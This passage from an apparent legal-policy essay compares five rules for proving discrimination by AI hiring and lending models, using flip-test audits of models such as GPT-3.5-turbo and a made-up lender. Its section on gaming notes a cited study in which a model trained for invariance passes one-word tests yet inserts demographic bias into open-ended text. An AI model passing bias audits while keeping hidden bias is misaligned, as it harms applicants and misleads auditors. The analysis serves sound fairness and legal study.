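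The settings can decide the case. Of the 376 women in the second woman's position, 241 had statistically significant claims with comparison groups of 15 and 352 did with groups of 250, although the bank's decisions were the same in both analyses.

### A gap above a stated tolerance

Under the fourth rule, a court judges the whole system rather than one person's file. A regulator or a group of claimants runs thousands of pairs through the system and shows that the signed gap exceeds both what noise can explain and a tolerance fixed in advance. The company can argue that the test used unrepresentative résumés, unusual names or the wrong settings.

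American courts already have a similar statistical test. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a hiring disparity of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on chance as the explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo's flips on race are nearly 14 standard deviations from an even split.

A large enough audit will make even a tiny gap statistically significant, so whether a model fails depends mostly on how large a gap the court tolerates. Based on the confidence intervals that Gao and colleagues report for 14 hiring models, ten fail if no gap is tolerated. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-5.1 clearly exceed it. With two points, only Llama-3.1-8B does.

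The four-fifths rule, the 80% warning line used by regulators, is far too loose for flip tests. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as a general convention in fairness research, and a judge might borrow it for that reason. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of all candidates, so its gap of 2.12 points means that it accepted Black-named candidates at about 98% of the rate for white-named ones, well above the rule's threshold. There is some reason to allow slack when comparing real applicants, because their qualifications differ, but a flip test compares résumés that are identical except for the name.

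Any tolerance above zero also permits some discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with *Teal*. A tolerance is easier to defend as a regulator's policy on which companies to investigate first. Even then, the rule misses a model whose flips in one direction cancel out its flips in the other.

### More likely than not

Under the fifth rule, the claimant shows that the decision on her own file flips when her protected trait is changed. She then uses a wider audit of the system to estimate whether a flip like hers was probably due to the trait or to noise.

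Let *b* be the number of flips against her group and *c* the number in its favour. Suppose that each flip is due either to noise or to the trait, that noise is equally likely to go either way, and that the trait never helps her group. All *c* favourable flips are then noise, and noise should account for about *c* of the adverse flips too. The other *b* − *c* are due to the trait, so

share of adverse flips due to the trait = (*b* − *c*) / *b*

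This is more than one half when *b* is more than twice *c*, which would meet the usual civil standard of proof. For GPT-3.5-turbo and a Black claimant, it is (953 − 443) / 953, or 54%. The table gives other results from the audit by Gao and colleagues.

| Model | Claimant | Flips against the claimant's group (*b*) | Flips in its favour (*c*) | Share due to the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Black applicant | 953 | 443 | 54% |
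| Llama-3.1-8B | Black applicant | 1,460 | 2,183 | None shown |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White applicant | 2,183 | 1,460 | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Man | 1,484 | 597 | 60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Man | 3,926 | 1,137 | 71% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap in the audit, but under this rule neither a Black nor a white applicant could win a claim over its decisions. A man rejected by Claude 3 Haiku would have the strongest case in the table.

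Courts have used the same arithmetic in toxic-injury cases. Suppose a birth defect normally affects 10 in 10,000 babies, but 25 in 10,000 when the mother took a drug. The drug accounts for 15 of those 25 cases, or 60%, although nobody can tell which 15. If the drug multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of cases it accounts for is (*R* − 1) / *R*, which exceeds one half when the risk more than doubles. Replacing *R* with *b*/*c* gives the formula for flips.

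In 1995, after the US Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the appeals court required the families to show that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects, which they couldn't do. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable even though its asbestos had raised a worker's risk of mesothelioma by only 18%. The court applied a special rule for that disease, which didn't require a doubling of risk.

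The percentages in the table are illustrations, not findings about real applicants, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Without reruns of identical files, "noise" here means any cause of a flip other than race or sex, such as a reaction to one particular name. If noise splits evenly but race sometimes helps Black applicants and sometimes hurts them, race also causes some of the favourable flips, and the formula understates the share due to race. Race could easily have such mixed effects in Llama-3.1-8B.

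The formula can also overstate the share when the model is partly random. In the warehouse example, only Greg is accepted in 33% of pairs and only Jamal in 18%, so the formula gives (33 − 18) / 33, or 45%. But if the random number stays the same when the name changes, only 25% of the rejected Jamals would have been hired as Greg. The noise no longer affects both names equally, because lowering Jamal's chances also makes him more likely to be rejected by chance. A claimant who can run her own file hundreds of times should rely on those runs instead.

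Sampling error also matters. If the flips are treated as independent, the 54% for GPT-3.5-turbo has a margin of error from about 48% to 58%. With 67 fewer adverse flips among the 24,024 pairs, the share would have been exactly half, and every Black claimant would have lost. The rule therefore has a sharp cutoff of its own. Paying each claimant 54% of her loss would avoid it, but American courts seldom award damages for discrimination this way.

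### The invented lender under all five rules

For the lender, assume that the model's output is the final decision and that the court accepts a flip without separate proof of intent.

| Rule | The 12 whose decisions flip | The 388 others who were rejected | What the lender would dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict invariance | All win | All lose | Whether the test used the right model and file |
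| Similar treatment for similar people | All win if the group letter adds no distance | Win only if the court compares scores | How far apart two applicants are |
| Counterfactual fairness | All win | 6 win on the lender's causal model, 30 on the claimants' | How group membership affects income and debts |
| Gap above a tolerance | Court orders the deduction removed if the tolerance is below 1.2 points | Same order | The tolerance and the choice of test files |
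| More likely than not | All win, since *b* is 12 and *c* is 0 | All lose | Whether the audit represents the claimant's case |

The 12 do well under almost every rule because the model has an explicit group column and no noise. Results vary much more across the rules for the 388, and only the second rule, applied to scores, accounts for what happened to each of them.

If the lender replaces the group column with a penalty for certain postcodes, claims under the first, fourth and fifth rules fail. A claim under the second depends on how much distance a postcode creates. Only counterfactual fairness directly addresses why group B lives in those postcodes.

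### What each side has to prove

Strict invariance is the easiest rule for a claimant to use, because she needs only her own file and access to the model. The fifth rule also requires an audit of the whole system, and the fourth requires an audit large enough to measure the gap precisely. Gao and colleagues could measure GPT-3.5-turbo's gap to within about 0.3 points because they had 24,024 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 1.5 points, so even a measured gap of 2.12 points wouldn't have clearly exceeded a tolerance of one point.

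A claimant's costs under the second rule depend on who has to define the distance between applicants. If a regulator publishes a measure for consumer credit, she can apply it. If she has to build and defend her own, she will need an expert on lending before she can file a claim. Counterfactual fairness is probably the most expensive rule to litigate, since each side will want its own expert on the causes of inequality.

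Moving the burden of proof to the defendant changes some of these results. In *Igen v Wong* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that once an applicant in Britain has raised a sufficient case, the employer must prove that the trait played no part in the decision. Showing that a flip was 67% likely to be noise, as the formula suggests for a white applicant and Llama-3.1-8B, wouldn't be enough.

### How a company could game the rules

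A company that knows the rule will build its model to pass, and under strict invariance it can do this by training the model to give the same answer whatever the name. That may be a real improvement, but it may also move the bias to places the test doesn't cover. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a small language model to be more helpful, with and without various penalties for reacting to race or sex. One penalty pushed the model towards the same next word whichever group the prompt mentioned. That model did well on tests with fixed answers, such as yes or no, but much less well in open-ended writing, where it inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar responses.

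None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before helpfulness training. A résumé-screening model could therefore answer "interview" for both Greg and Jamal but write the recruiter a less enthusiastic summary of Jamal. A flip test that recorded only the one-word answer would miss the difference.

Under the fourth rule, a lender can most easily manipulate the result by choosing which files to test. The lender's signed gap is 1.2% among its 1,000 applicants from group B. If it adds 9,000 people far from the cut-off, the gap falls to 0.12%, but the 12 applicants are no better off. Changing the training data can be similarly misleading. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites 2026 work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' success rates. Traditional measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies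 still showed a disparity of about 10%.

The fifth rule rewards companies for making their models more erratic. If GPT-3.5-turbo produced another 500 random flips in each direction, the counts would be 1,453 and 943, and the share due to race would fall from 54% to 35%. The model would be just as biased and less reliable, but no claimant would meet the standard. The signed gap would still be 2.12 points, so the added flips would not change the result under the fourth rule.

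Most gaming of the second and third rules would happen before any test, when the distance or causal model is chosen. For example, a lender that persuaded a regulator to give postcodes a lot of weight could use them openly.

### Fit with existing statutes

Strict invariance is closest to the but-for test in *Bostock* and to section 1981, if the model is stable and the court doesn't require separate proof of intent. It also fits British direct discrimination law.

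The second rule is too broad for a discrimination statute. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) equates individual unfairness with disparate treatment, and measures it by comparing a person's outcome with the average outcome of the people most similar to her. That measure could flag Barbara, whom a court might jail because she moved house a month later than Alex. Her treatment may be unfair, but no protected trait explains it. A court applying Title VII would have to limit the rule to differences linked to a protected trait, as the EEOC did when it compared Jones's pay with that of white employees.

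Counterfactual fairness belongs with disparate impact and indirect discrimination, so the federal retreat has made it least useful in American lending.

The fourth and fifth rules could work together under Title VII. In *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court let the government first prove that discrimination was the employer's standard operating procedure. The employer then had to show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting each applicant. A signed gap could be evidence at the first stage, but *Teamsters* requires a pattern of intentional discrimination, so intent would still be disputed. At the second stage, an employer using GPT-3.5-turbo would have to prove that a Black applicant's flip was probably noise. Under the formula's assumptions, only 46% of such flips were noise.
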